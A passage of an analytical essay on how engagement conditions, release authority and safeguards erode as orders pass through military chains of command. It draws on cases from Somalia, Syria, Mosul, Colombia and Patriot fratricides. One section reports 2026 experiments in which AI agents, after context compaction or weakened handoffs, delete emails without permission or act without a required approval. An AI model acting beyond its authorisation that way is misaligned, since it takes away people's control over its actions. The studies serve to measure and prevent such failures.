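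The Pentagon's law of war manual, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, supports senior approval on the grounds that senior commanders probably understand the wider situation better and have more resources for taking precautions. Supporters of delegation reply that troops under fire can't wait. They also say delegation changes only who can approve the use of weapons, since a junior commander remains bound by the law, the rules of engagement and any limits the senior one sets, and can lose the authority if he uses it badly. But he also has to weigh a military gain against civilian lives roughly as his superior would, and the battalion commanders in Shattuck's study accepted only about half of their subordinates' guesses at their intent.

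### Training judgement instead of writing longer rules

Hays Parks, a senior international lawyer for the US Army, argued in a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article that no set of rules can replace the judgement of the person facing the threat. He wrote that "less always is better than more" when drafting rules for a particular operation. He wanted any additions written at the lowest possible level, in coordination with higher headquarters.

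Parks gave an example from the 1986 bombing of Libya, when an Air Force headquarters ordered F-111 crews not to bomb unless all their targeting systems were working, although they could aim accurately without the backups. One crew made the long flight to Tripoli, found its target and did not bomb it. Parks blamed excessive concern about civilian casualties. He also wanted to remove the standard instruction to minimise such casualties, because he thought it confused planners and demanded more than the law did. Shortening the rules would not have been neutral, because someone had to choose which conditions to cut, and Parks would have cut one that protected civilians.

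On 14 February 1993, an American platoon in Somalia was searching a village for weapons when its leader saw two men running between the buildings of an abandoned military compound and ordered a chase. He and a sergeant fired into the air to make them stop. Specialist James Mowris followed one of the men into some bushes and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt. The shot killed the man, Osman Asir, who was unarmed.

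A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, but the panel also criticised his superiors for not stating the rules clearly. It found that firing warning shots at civilians who were suspected only because they were running showed negligence in the chain of command. The commander who had convened the court later set the conviction aside.

In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994), Martins, then an Army major, used the case to attack what he called the "legislative" model, in which an army tries to control soldiers by issuing written rules, interpreting them and punishing breaches. He argued that soldiers under stress fall back on whatever repetition or vivid experience has fixed in their minds, so most of the rules' effect has to come from training before the shooting starts. He proposed a short set of standing rules for every soldier, practised in realistic scenarios, and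 a standard format for adding rules for each operation. He wanted this training to prevent both Mowris's error and the hesitation of the sentries in Beirut.

The trial record supports part of this. Mowris's platoon had received no training on the written rules from higher headquarters and did not understand them. But that shows only that issuing rules without teaching them is dangerous. Testing Martins's proposal would require comparing soldiers who had practised a few simple rules with soldiers who had practised longer ones.

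The case also suggests that training does not get rid of the relay. Mowris had just seen or heard two of his leaders fire to stop running men, and a soldier who had never studied the rules could reasonably conclude that they allowed it. Practice also cannot teach soldiers which officer will hold release authority in a future operation or when a permission will expire. Good judgement also depends on good information, which the captain of the *Vincennes* did not have.

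### When a strike counts as self-defence

Any system of central approval has to make an exception for people under attack. In Syria, a secret special operations unit called Task Force 9 ran the American side of the ground war. Its planned strikes could involve analysts, military lawyers and days of drone surveillance, but a strike in self-defence could skip much of this. By late 2018 the task force was classing about 80 percent of its strikes as self-defence, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), although its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines. A passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money attributes the figure to an Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes.

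Officials told the newspaper that the unit had misused the label to get round the safeguards (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who helped write an official study of civilian casualties, said the casualty rate in Syria rose every year the cell operated and was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who had directed such strikes, defends the cells in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He writes that American special operators were often at or near the front, and that in any case the rules set no distance limit on self-defence. Gun trucks driving to attack friendly troops are a threat even from miles away, and so is artillery within range. He argues that every strike had to meet the same tests of identification and risk to civilians, and that a senior commander either approved it or had delegated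 the power to do so.

Bryant is right that the percentage alone does not show abuse, since a unit supporting allies in daily combat would record many defensive strikes even if it labeled them honestly. But the label was open to abuse because the people who wanted to strike also decided whether "hostile intent" was present, which determined how much outside scrutiny the strike would receive. A stricter approval process would have given them more reason to avoid it by calling a strike defensive.

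Suppose the full approval process stops 90 percent of the mistaken strikes that go through it. If 80 percent of strikes bypass it, and mistakes are equally common in both groups, it stops only 18 percent of all mistaken strikes. Making the process perfect would raise that to 20 percent, while halving the share of strikes that bypass it would raise it to 54 percent. A supporter of central control could fairly answer that this supports narrowing the exception rather than giving up central approval.

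The best-documented case is a strike near the Syrian town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019. A jet dropped three bombs where women and children were sheltering, and the strike was logged as self-defence. Central Command later said that allied Syrian forces had been in danger of being overrun. It also said that 80 people had died: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 whose status was unclear. The officer who ordered the strike had checked a standard-definition video feed and seen no civilians.

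A drone with a better camera was filming the same ground for an operations centre in Qatar. The staff there did not know the secretive task force was about to strike, and the task force did not know about the drone. According to The New York Times, the drone's video showed women, children and two or three armed men who were not fighting.

General Michael Garrett reached a more favourable conclusion in the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). He found that the ground commander had confirmed a hostile act or intent, had been told repeatedly that no civilians were in the area, and had acted within the rules while relying on data that were not fully accurate. Garrett had access to secret evidence that the reporters may not have seen, but his published summary omits it. Even on his account, a strike that complied with the rules killed civilians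 whom another part of the same military could see.

### Lowering approval in the battle for Mosul

By December 2016, Iraqi forces had been fighting for two months to retake Mosul and were taking heavy losses. Central Command changed the rules to let the task force commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, delegate approval of certain strikes. On 26 December he issued a directive that also moved more coalition advisers close to the front. Some of them could now call in air strikes without going through a strike cell, according to Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017).

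Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, an adviser south of the city, showed a reporter how this worked. An Iraqi general called to say his troops were under mortar fire. Browning phoned colleagues at a nearby base and asked them to find and destroy the mortar. Before the change, he said, such a request would have gone "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". Iraqi forces advanced faster after the directive and had relatively few casualties in the first days of the attack on western Mosul.

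On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in western Mosul set off further explosions that killed more than 100 civilians, according to The Intercept's *Civilian Casualties Soared in Iraq and Syria in 2017* (2018). Early reports put the toll as high as 200 or more. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns* (2017) argued that without the strike cell, aircraft could now attack crowded districts with less information, less time to look for civilians and less advice on which bomb to use. But it also listed the faster pace of the battle, the dense population and Islamic State's use of human shields as other possible reasons for rising deaths.

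Townsend described the procedural changes as "relatively minor" and said they had played no part in the March deaths, though he conceded that the coalition "probably had a role in those casualties" (The Washington Times, 2017). He attributed the wider rise to the narrow streets of western Mosul, two and a half years of enemy preparation and the many civilians still there. His spokesman said that every strike still had to meet the same standard and needed approval from both a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer.

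Official statements also differed on whether the rules had changed. The coalition's spokesman confirmed in February that the directive had adjusted the rules of engagement, but a Pentagon spokesman said in March that there had been no loosening. Both statements could be true if "loosening" refers only to whom troops may attack and on what evidence, and not to the release authority, which had changed.

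The casualty totals cannot show whether delegation increased civilian deaths. Coalition aircraft released more than 7,000 weapons in January and February 2017, the most in any two months of the campaign up to then, so deaths would probably have risen under the old procedure too. The coalition had acknowledged 220 civilian casualties since 2014, while the monitoring group Airwars counted 2,700 deaths. By January 2019 the official figure was 1,190 deaths and Airwars' was at least 7,200, according to The Cipher Brief. Testing the effect of delegation would require comparing deaths per strike under each procedure, for similar targets in similarly built-up areas.

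A Pentagon review completed in April 2018 does not settle the question. Bryant quotes its finding that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties", but according to its first footnote, the review does not try to explain what caused the increase between 2015 and 2017. Two analysts who had advised its authors pointed this out in Just Security. The Pentagon also blacked out the findings on civilian casualties in cities, which matter most for Mosul.

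The review relied heavily on interviews. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, two members of the study group objected that interviews rarely reveal misidentified targets, because soldiers generally do not know when they have made this mistake. Their objection was to a finding about how troops identify targets, but it also applies to the finding on delegation, since a junior commander who approved a mistaken strike might not know it either. Human Rights Watch's concern is therefore plausible but unproven, and the official finding does little to rebut it.

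### Colombia's redesigned safeguards

The joint programme against drug flights offers a better test of specific safeguards. The United States suspended it in Peru and Colombia after the missionaries' deaths in April 2001, and restarted it in Colombia in August 2003 under a written agreement with the Colombian government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined the restarted programme's first two years in *Drug Control* (2005).

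| Safeguard | How it worked | What the auditors reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist | Listed each step, with the exact words for confirming it | Crews followed it in the missions the auditors observed |
| Three US safety monitors | One on the tracker aircraft, one in Bogotá and one in Florida; any of them could stop a mission | Objections in ten missions by June 2005, two of them over checklist errors |
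| Separate satellite channel for the monitors | The mission stopped if they lost contact with one another | This happened three times |
| Language rules | Monitors had to be fluent in Spanish, and most Colombian crew members proficient in English | Annual tests for both |
| Yearly recertification | The president had to approve US help again each year | Certified in May 2003 and July 2004 |
| Video review | Crews recorded each mission once they had found the plane | US and Colombian managers checked the recordings against the list |

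The monitors were the biggest change. Unlike the Americans on board in Peru, a monitor who doubted that a plane was smuggling could stop the mission by withdrawing the tracker aircraft and every other American resource. The monitors also had no duty to catch smugglers. Their ten objections are the best evidence that the safeguard had some effect, though the auditors did not say how many of those missions would otherwise have ended in a shooting.

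Interceptions also took longer than many in Peru. Managers and monitors said an interception usually lasted about 25 minutes, from first sighting the plane to forcing it down.

The auditors watched recordings instead of relying only on written assurances. But they reviewed only some of the missions and did not explain in their report how those were chosen. They observed the start of one mission in person, and the crew presumably knew they were there.

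The programme also intercepted very few planes. Between October 2003 and July 2005, the Colombian Air Force pursued about 390 suspicious radar tracks and located 48 aircraft. Even if none of those 48 encounters had killed an innocent person, the true risk could have been as high as 6 percent per encounter. Two years without a known case of mistaken identity would prove little, because Peru's programme had run for six years before its first.

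Part of any improvement may have come from attempting fewer interceptions. Under the old programme, any Colombian Air Force plane could intercept a suspect anywhere in the country. The new one required a tracker aircraft, and in 2004 three aircraft had to cover an area the size of Texas and California combined, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop. The governments also introduced the safeguards together, and Colombia's crews and commanders were different from Peru's. We therefore cannot tell from the results which safeguard mattered most, or whether the same package would have worked in Peru.

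The auditors mainly recommended measurable targets for reducing drug flights. They had good reason, since only one mission had led to a drug seizure. But such targets could give managers the same motive to overlook skipped steps that officers had in Peru, unless skipped steps also counted against the programme.

### How good is the evidence for each safeguard?

Backbriefs have been tested most directly, and they did not prevent the misunderstandings in Shattuck's battalions. Martins recommended combining backbriefs with rehearsals and role-playing, which would at least make officers discuss some of the cases the plan leaves out.

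Read-back is a simpler method, in which the listener repeats a message word for word and the sender corrects any mistake, as pilots and air traffic controllers do. In Peru, it could have revealed that nobody had heard the plane's registration number. It would not have helped with "presence" in Beirut, because people can repeat a word correctly without agreeing on what it means. Colombia's fixed phrases go further, because crews learn beforehand what each one means. However, the auditors did not measure how many errors the phrases prevented.

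The two cards in Beirut are the best argument for giving everyone the same rules. The US Navy had standardised its peacetime rules in 1981, after a period that Parks called only slightly short of anarchy. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs tried to extend common rules to all forces, with limited success on land. Parks thought this was partly because rules that suited a fighter crew might not suit a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile. Where the rules have to differ, commanders can at least explain why.

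Expiry dates make inaction safer, because a permission ends unless someone renews it. Peru's programme was still running in 2001 on a presidential determination from December 1994, but Colombia's needed a new one every year. Before each renewal, the president had to certify that Colombia had effective means of identifying and warning aircraft, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 109-13*. The value of this certification depends on what the inspectors examine. The 2004 team read documents, interviewed people and watched training and exercises. These checks could show that the procedure existed and that crews had learned it, but crews may behave differently during a real chase.

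Independent review of recordings has the strongest support, because recordings exposed the omissions in Peru after years of favourable reports. Colombia adopted only part of this measure, since the programme's own managers did the reviewing. Army Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes to how US investigates, reports civilian* (2019) reported that the 2018 Pentagon review suggested boards overseen by the next level of command. Such a board would be outside the unit but still inside its chain of command, where officers may share an interest in a good record.

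After the Baghuz strike, the unit that had ordered it made the only immediate assessment and found that few civilians had died. An Air Force lawyer in Qatar, whose colleagues had watched video from another drone, challenged the assessment. Garrett's 20-person committee later reviewed 29 hours of video and rejected the lawyer's complaint, so outside reviewers can disagree with one another. Gene Tate, who examined the case for the Pentagon's inspector general, obtained video from several drones but could not find footage from the one the task force had used to call in the strike.

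## Do AI agents pass on conditions more faithfully than people?

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise reports and draft orders for military headquarters. They can also work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and hand parts of them to other agents. In either role, a model can lose or change an engagement condition when it passes a message on, as a tired staff officer might. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the best models copy a message almost perfectly when told to pass on all of it. When they have to summarise, they tend to drop much the same things as people do, including exceptions, degrees of certainty and instructions to wait for permission.

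### Language models on the staff

In April 2026, a brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used language models in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers described the results for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. When the division's order arrived, they used an AI tool to list its tasks, constraints and deadlines. They sent a warning order to their battalions within an hour, though Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a figure of under half an hour. Later the lead planner described the plan aloud for twenty minutes, and another tool turned the transcript into a draft brigade order in thirty minutes.

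Reports going up the chain also passed through models. In an interview transcribed in Wright (2026), *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that drones produced more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days and that AI processed all of them. That is about one report every 35 seconds, day and night, so officers probably saw only the model's summaries of most of them.

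The staff officers found wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Units use phase lines and control measures, which are lines and areas on a map, to know when to move and where they may fire, so a mistake in one can change an engagement condition. The officers credit the catches to their section chiefs, who refused to trust unchecked output. The officers' account cannot include errors that nobody caught. The brigade did not let models write the commander's intent or authorise fire.

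Other parts of the US military are also adopting AI. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has reached 1.5 million users. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* adds that the network does not select or strike targets by itself. At an exercise in Morocco, staff used Anthropic's Claude model to query the battlefield data in Maven, the system that some officers had expected to flag the outdated record at Minab. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), one officer said that a decision that might once have taken two or three hours took three minutes. A person approved the target, but three minutes leaves little time to compare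 a summary with the reports behind it.

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, but warns that cutting too many experts would make the headquarters fragile. Smaller staffs could mean fewer handovers, but at Fort Polk the staff also caught the errors.

### Copying the whole message

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested relays in which every model had to reissue the complete message. Each message contained twelve invented facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, about a job such as moving a company's software. Each model received only the previous model's version, and there were six handoffs. Zeng compared free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and three structured formats.

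A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every format, and all of them when instructed to copy exactly. The lowest figure is equivalent to keeping about 99.5 percent at each handover, better than the 98 percent in the most optimistic row of the loss formula's table. If each of the five parts of an engagement condition independently had a 97.3 percent chance of surviving the whole relay, the condition would have an 87 percent chance of arriving complete. Most of the small loss occurred when the first model converted the original into the required format, so an "unless" clause or an expiry time should usually survive such a relay if the first model includes it.

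A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 61 to 82 percent of the facts. By the same calculation, a five-part condition would arrive complete 9 to 36 percent of the time. This matters because the officers from Fort Polk want models that run on local hardware when communications fail, and such models are usually smaller than those in data centres.

The format made a large difference to the small model. With a form of six fixed fields, including constraints and prohibitions, it lost 20 percent of the facts at the first step but less than 5 percentage points more over the next five. With prose and an instruction to copy exactly, it lost only 4 percent at the first step but another 14.5 points over the next five. If these later rates of loss continued, the form would preserve more facts than the prose after nine or ten handovers, about as many levels as American rules of engagement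 can pass through.

In another test, Zeng had a program replace the name of the person responsible for a task with another plausible name after the third handover. Three handovers later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. Zeng ran this test only with the small model, but a stronger model couldn't have corrected the name from the text alone, because nothing else in the message indicated the right one. If someone typed 0900 instead of 0600 as an order's expiry time, a faithful relay would pass the wrong time, three hours too late, to everyone below. The outdated record at Minab was an error of this kind.

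### Passing on "the important parts"

Headquarters seldom forward an order unchanged, but select what matters to the units below them, as the officers who write pocket cards do. The first experiment in *Lost Before Translation* is closer to that practice, because each model had to share "the important parts" with the next. The researchers tracked 26 details from a 195-word news story about library renovations. About nine remained after 100 steps, and most of the loss came in the first 20. Asking the last model to write for a human reader did not recover any of the lost details.

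Some kinds of detail survived much better than others:

| Kind of detail | Share left after 100 steps | Similar part of an order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 100% | Where the permission applies |
| Organisation | 50% | Which force is hostile |
| Date | 35% | Expiry on a set date |
| Duration | Under 25% | Expiry after a set period |
| Hedged statement | Under 25% | Standard of evidence |

Hedged statements had a half-life of one step. These figures come from 100 runs of one article, which contained only one place, one duration and two hedges, so the percentages would probably differ for another text. But the order in which details were lost is worrying for anyone passing on an engagement condition, because the name of the enemy would tend to survive more steps than the degree of certainty required before attacking.

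A second experiment used ten texts about artificial sweeteners, written with different degrees of confidence. Their confidence ratings initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 (very tentative) to 10 (absolutely certain). After 100 steps, they all converged on about 4.4. Graeber and colleagues found something similar in people after only one retelling. If this also happens with orders, a rule that demands near certainty and one that accepts a reasonable suspicion would end up sounding much alike. Readers found texts from the ends of the chains more credible than the originals but learned fewer facts from them.

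The instruction probably explains much of the difference from Zeng's results, though the studies also used different models and *Lost Before Translation* ran far longer chains. A staff that wants a condition to survive should require it to be copied in full rather than let a model decide whether it is important.

### "Don't act until I tell you to"

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. The agent then continues from the summary, in effect relaying its orders to itself.

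In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how compacting an agent's context into a summary affects an instruction that works like release authority. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers told it to continue but didn't give it permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction, and it was missing from the summary in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions.

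So in 47 sessions the agent had lost the instruction but happened to delete nothing. Someone who looked only at the inbox would have counted those sessions as successes, just as officials could believe that Peru's procedure worked as long as no innocent family had died.

The researchers then added 15 different standing instructions to long conversations and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17 percent of them. But with a tenth as much text to compress, about 90 percent survived in one of the settings. No method kept more than 29 percent of 126 constraints that software developers had written for real projects.

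*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. This resembles the finding from 215 departments that control by results passes down a hierarchy better than control of how people work. The 2026 paper also found that compaction hardly changed the scores of the models with the largest memory on standard tasks, so a test that checks only whether an agent finishes the job would miss most of the problem.

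### When a requirement becomes advice

Agents can also pass on a condition but stop treating it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents office tasks that needed an approval nobody had granted, such as sending a vendor a document before security staff had reviewed it. One model read the full file and correctly concluded that the task had to wait. A second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full policy. In one example, the second model called the approval a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third noted that the approval was missing and tried to send the document anyway.

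When the handoff stated the requirement in full, the third model never took a forbidden action. The other results depended on how the second model wrote it:

- Light summaries weakened the requirement in 25 percent of cases, but no forbidden action followed.
- What the researchers called a normal handoff weakened it every time, and the third model took a forbidden action in 54 percent of cases.
- Handoffs that deferred responsibility for the approval weakened it in 77 percent of cases, and forbidden actions followed in 61 percent.

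These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers designed several handoffs to put pressure on the requirement, and the third model's instructions allowed it to proceed despite a mere caveat. But the same mechanism appeared in Peru, where compulsory visual signals came to seem optional.

Agents can also add to the instructions they pass on. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), one model split up a set of factual questions and passed each to another model that could search the web. The first model often added wrong assumptions. When it was given a question about the release year of the book *The Calamity Club*, its request to the searcher was for a film. On facts too recent to be in the models' training data, a single agent that did its own searching was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when it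 had to delegate. Searchers also failed to report that a website had blocked them, so the first model kept sending the same request. A similar missing report could leave a commander unable to tell whether a search had found no civilians or had not been possible.

### Working from the last version or the original

Many of these losses build up because each agent works from its predecessor's version. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player had to discover. The study compared a single agent that played eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth game, the chain had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four.

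Giving each new agent the full record removed the loss, so changing agents did not itself cause it. Liu then kept the 300-character limit but let the writer of each note read the record of every earlier game. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, changed little.

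With orders, unlike in these games, somebody knows the rules at the start. Liu's result applies more directly to what troops learn on the spot, for example that farmers in one valley dig their ditches at night. A patrol may need several weeks to learn that this digging is an exception to its usual signs of hostile intent, and a series of short handover notes could leave out the evidence before anyone recognised the pattern. The remedy also works for written rules. In Peru, anyone who had checked the president's memorandum would have found the missing signals.

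Repeated editing carries a similar risk. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make a complicated change to a document and then, in a fresh session, to reverse it. A perfect editor would return the original. After ten such pairs of edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of about 25 percent of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50 percent. A loss of only about 1.4 percent per edit adds up to 25 percent after 20 edits.

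The models made few errors, but those errors were serious and the models did not flag them. In rules of engagement, which staff revise for every operation, one such error could be a missing "unless" clause in a document that otherwise reads well. Scores after two edits poorly predicted scores after twenty, so staff who tried out a model for a day might trust it too much. The models did best with computer code, and 17 of the 19 could edit Python files with essentially no loss. They generally did worse with ordinary prose, the form in which rules of engagement are written.

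### Are people worse?

None of these experiments used engagement orders, and the people had different tasks from the models. Graeber and colleagues' volunteers described a forecast from memory, while Zeng's models had the text available. A person with the text could also have copied it without losing anything. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give staff officers and models the same rules and instructions, then record which parts of each condition reached the last reader.

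Liu's study comes closest to directly comparing AI agents with people, because it follows an earlier experiment in which chains of eight people left one another messages about unfamiliar video games. Those chains learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing, while Liu's models learned about half as fast in chains as alone. This comparison favours people, but the two studies used different games, and each person played two lives before writing a message, while each model played one.

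Results for models also go out of date within months. In Laban and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4o ended with 15 percent of the content intact and its later GPT 5.4 with 72 percent. But better models may not remove every kind of loss. Liu tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that stronger models still lost information in the chain, though on harder games.

Using one model at every level would create another problem, because copies of the same model are more likely to overlook the same clause than officers at different headquarters are. Those officers have different habits, so one may notice what another left out. The loss formula is also least reliable when losses share a cause.

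### Keeping conditions out of the summary

Much of the loss occurred because conditions were left in text that a model was allowed to shorten. Wang and colleagues used a separate tool to extract the user's standing instructions and attach them to each new summary. More than 90 percent of the instructions then remained, and models obeyed them in 93 to 96 percent of tests.

Sun and colleagues replayed 64 mostly damaged handoffs, which had led to forbidden actions 85 percent of the time. Restoring the full requirement reduced this to zero. Telling the third model to check for authorisation reduced it to under 2 percent but did not repair the handoffs, so another agent that received one without being told to check would probably make the same mistake.

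The approval was missing in every one of these tasks, so an agent that always stopped would have had a perfect score. In a related test, adding a bare order to stop prevented every forbidden action. However, an agent told to stop but not told what would allow it to go on may hold back when it should act. The study did not test for that failure, which is the one that mattered for the sentries in Beirut.

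*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that separate software, rather than the models, determine at each handoff what the next agent may do, which could never exceed what either the previous agent or the original user was allowed to do. Handoffs would also list verified facts, unverified guesses and known gaps in separate fields, which might have kept the word "possible" attached to the *Vincennes*'s F-14. The limit on permissions resembles the American rule that lower commanders may generally only tighten the conditions they receive. Software can easily enforce such a limit on an action like sending a file, but it has no comparable way to check whether a man carrying a yellow jerry can has shown hostile intent.

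## What changes when the last link in the chain is a machine?

A soldier at the end of a chain of command interprets an order once more before firing, but a machine applies its settings as they stand. A gun set to fire at vehicles moving faster than 40 kilometres an hour will use the same limit at midnight as at noon, even if a bomb killed half the patrol in between. Using a machine removes one point where people can widen or lose conditions. It also adds an earlier point where this can happen, because someone has to turn the order into settings, and the machine cannot ask what the commander meant.

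An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone activates it. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile set in advance, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains. Militaries have used simple versions for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several that can fire without a human decision under defined conditions, including the Patriot air defence system and Aegis, the combat system aboard the *Vincennes*.

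### Turning one sentence into numbers

Take another made-up order, this time for a gun at the gate of a base: "Stop vehicles that ignore warnings and approach at speed." A sentry could start work with that. An engineer needs numbers, and might choose these:

- Speed: more than 40 km/h.
- Warnings: a flashing light and a recorded shout at 200 metres, and again at 150 metres, for any vehicle above that speed.
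- Distance: fire if the vehicle has had both warnings and is still above 40 km/h when it crosses a line 100 metres from the gate.

A car at 60 km/h takes six seconds to get from the first warning to the line. The settings work for the obvious case, an attacker who drives straight at the gate at that speed, but less well for other drivers.

| Vehicle | What the gun does | What the commander would want |
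| --- | --- | --- |
| A bomber who keeps to 35 km/h all the way | Nothing | Stop it |
| A truck that creeps to 90 metres and then accelerates | Nothing, since it has had no warnings | Stop it |
| A driver at 60 km/h with the sun in his eyes and the radio on | Fires | Hold fire |
| A truck with worn brakes, slowing hard but still at 45 km/h at the line | Fires | Hold fire |
| A father who sees the warnings but is rushing a bleeding child to the base's medics | Fires | Probably hold fire |

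Different numbers would only exchange some of these errors for others, because harmless and dangerous vehicles overlap on all three measurements. Raising the limit to 60 km/h would spare the truck with worn brakes but also let a bomber drive faster. Even if only one harmless driver in 10,000 missed both warnings and crossed the line too fast, a gun with these settings would fire on nine innocent vehicles a month in traffic like Beirut airport's 3,000 vehicles a day.

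The trigger is the easiest of the condition's five parts to convert, but even there the word "ignore" changes meaning. A driver ignores a warning by noticing it and disregarding it, whereas the gun can register only that it gave a warning and the vehicle did not slow down. The standard of evidence becomes a measurement requirement, such as three radar readings in a row. Those readings can make it very certain that a truck is doing 45 km/h, but no more certain that the truck carries a bomb.

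No sensor can verify release authority. A key or a code can show that someone turned the gun on, but not whether that person was entitled to do so or understood the settings. Sensors can't detect most exceptions either. A transponder could identify the base's own ambulances, but no instrument on the gate detects that a man is surrendering or fleeing from shellfire. A clock is enough to apply an expiry at 0600, but an expiry "when the ceasefire begins" requires a message from someone who knows that it has begun.

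The engineer who picks the numbers is another link in the chain, and may have picked them years earlier while working for a manufacturer far from the base. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. A cautionary remark like General Schwarzkopf's before the Gulf War would not affect the gun unless someone translated the remark into a new setting.

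With a machine, the commander gets settings that people can read, copy exactly and test against recordings of a thousand vehicles before anyone loads the gun. Nobody could do that with what Captain Medina's soldiers thought he had told them to do at My Lai. But if the settings are wrong, every gun that uses them will make the same mistake.

### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would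 have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered, but the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

Under the first guidance, units were not to use the Patriot's automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot faced ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for operators to control every step.

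Late on 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery's crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the software classified targets partly by their flight profile and the lack of a reply from their identification transponder. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

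The crew had about a minute. They queried the transponder, got no answer and fired, as the rules on self-defence against such missiles allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed, but they had learned in training to engage early and trust the system.

The Tornado's transponder did not respond because of a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought the limited communications might explain the missing codes, and that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the plane.

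US Central Command also found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the transponder, which the British board listed as one of eight contributory factors. The board's account is more useful for preventing another case. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. Commanders therefore had good reason to expect that some friendly planes would not answer an identification signal.

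Hawley links the shootdown to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. It is therefore unclear whether somebody approved the shot or just failed to stop it.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

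On 2 April, Patriot units near Karbala reported an incoming missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were already set to engage the supposed missile automatically, and only the launchers' standby status kept them from firing. A battery fired, and its missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier.

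In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and left the decision to fire for later. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The effect of his order depended on the mode, which the order did not mention, so even a perfect read-back would not have revealed the problem.

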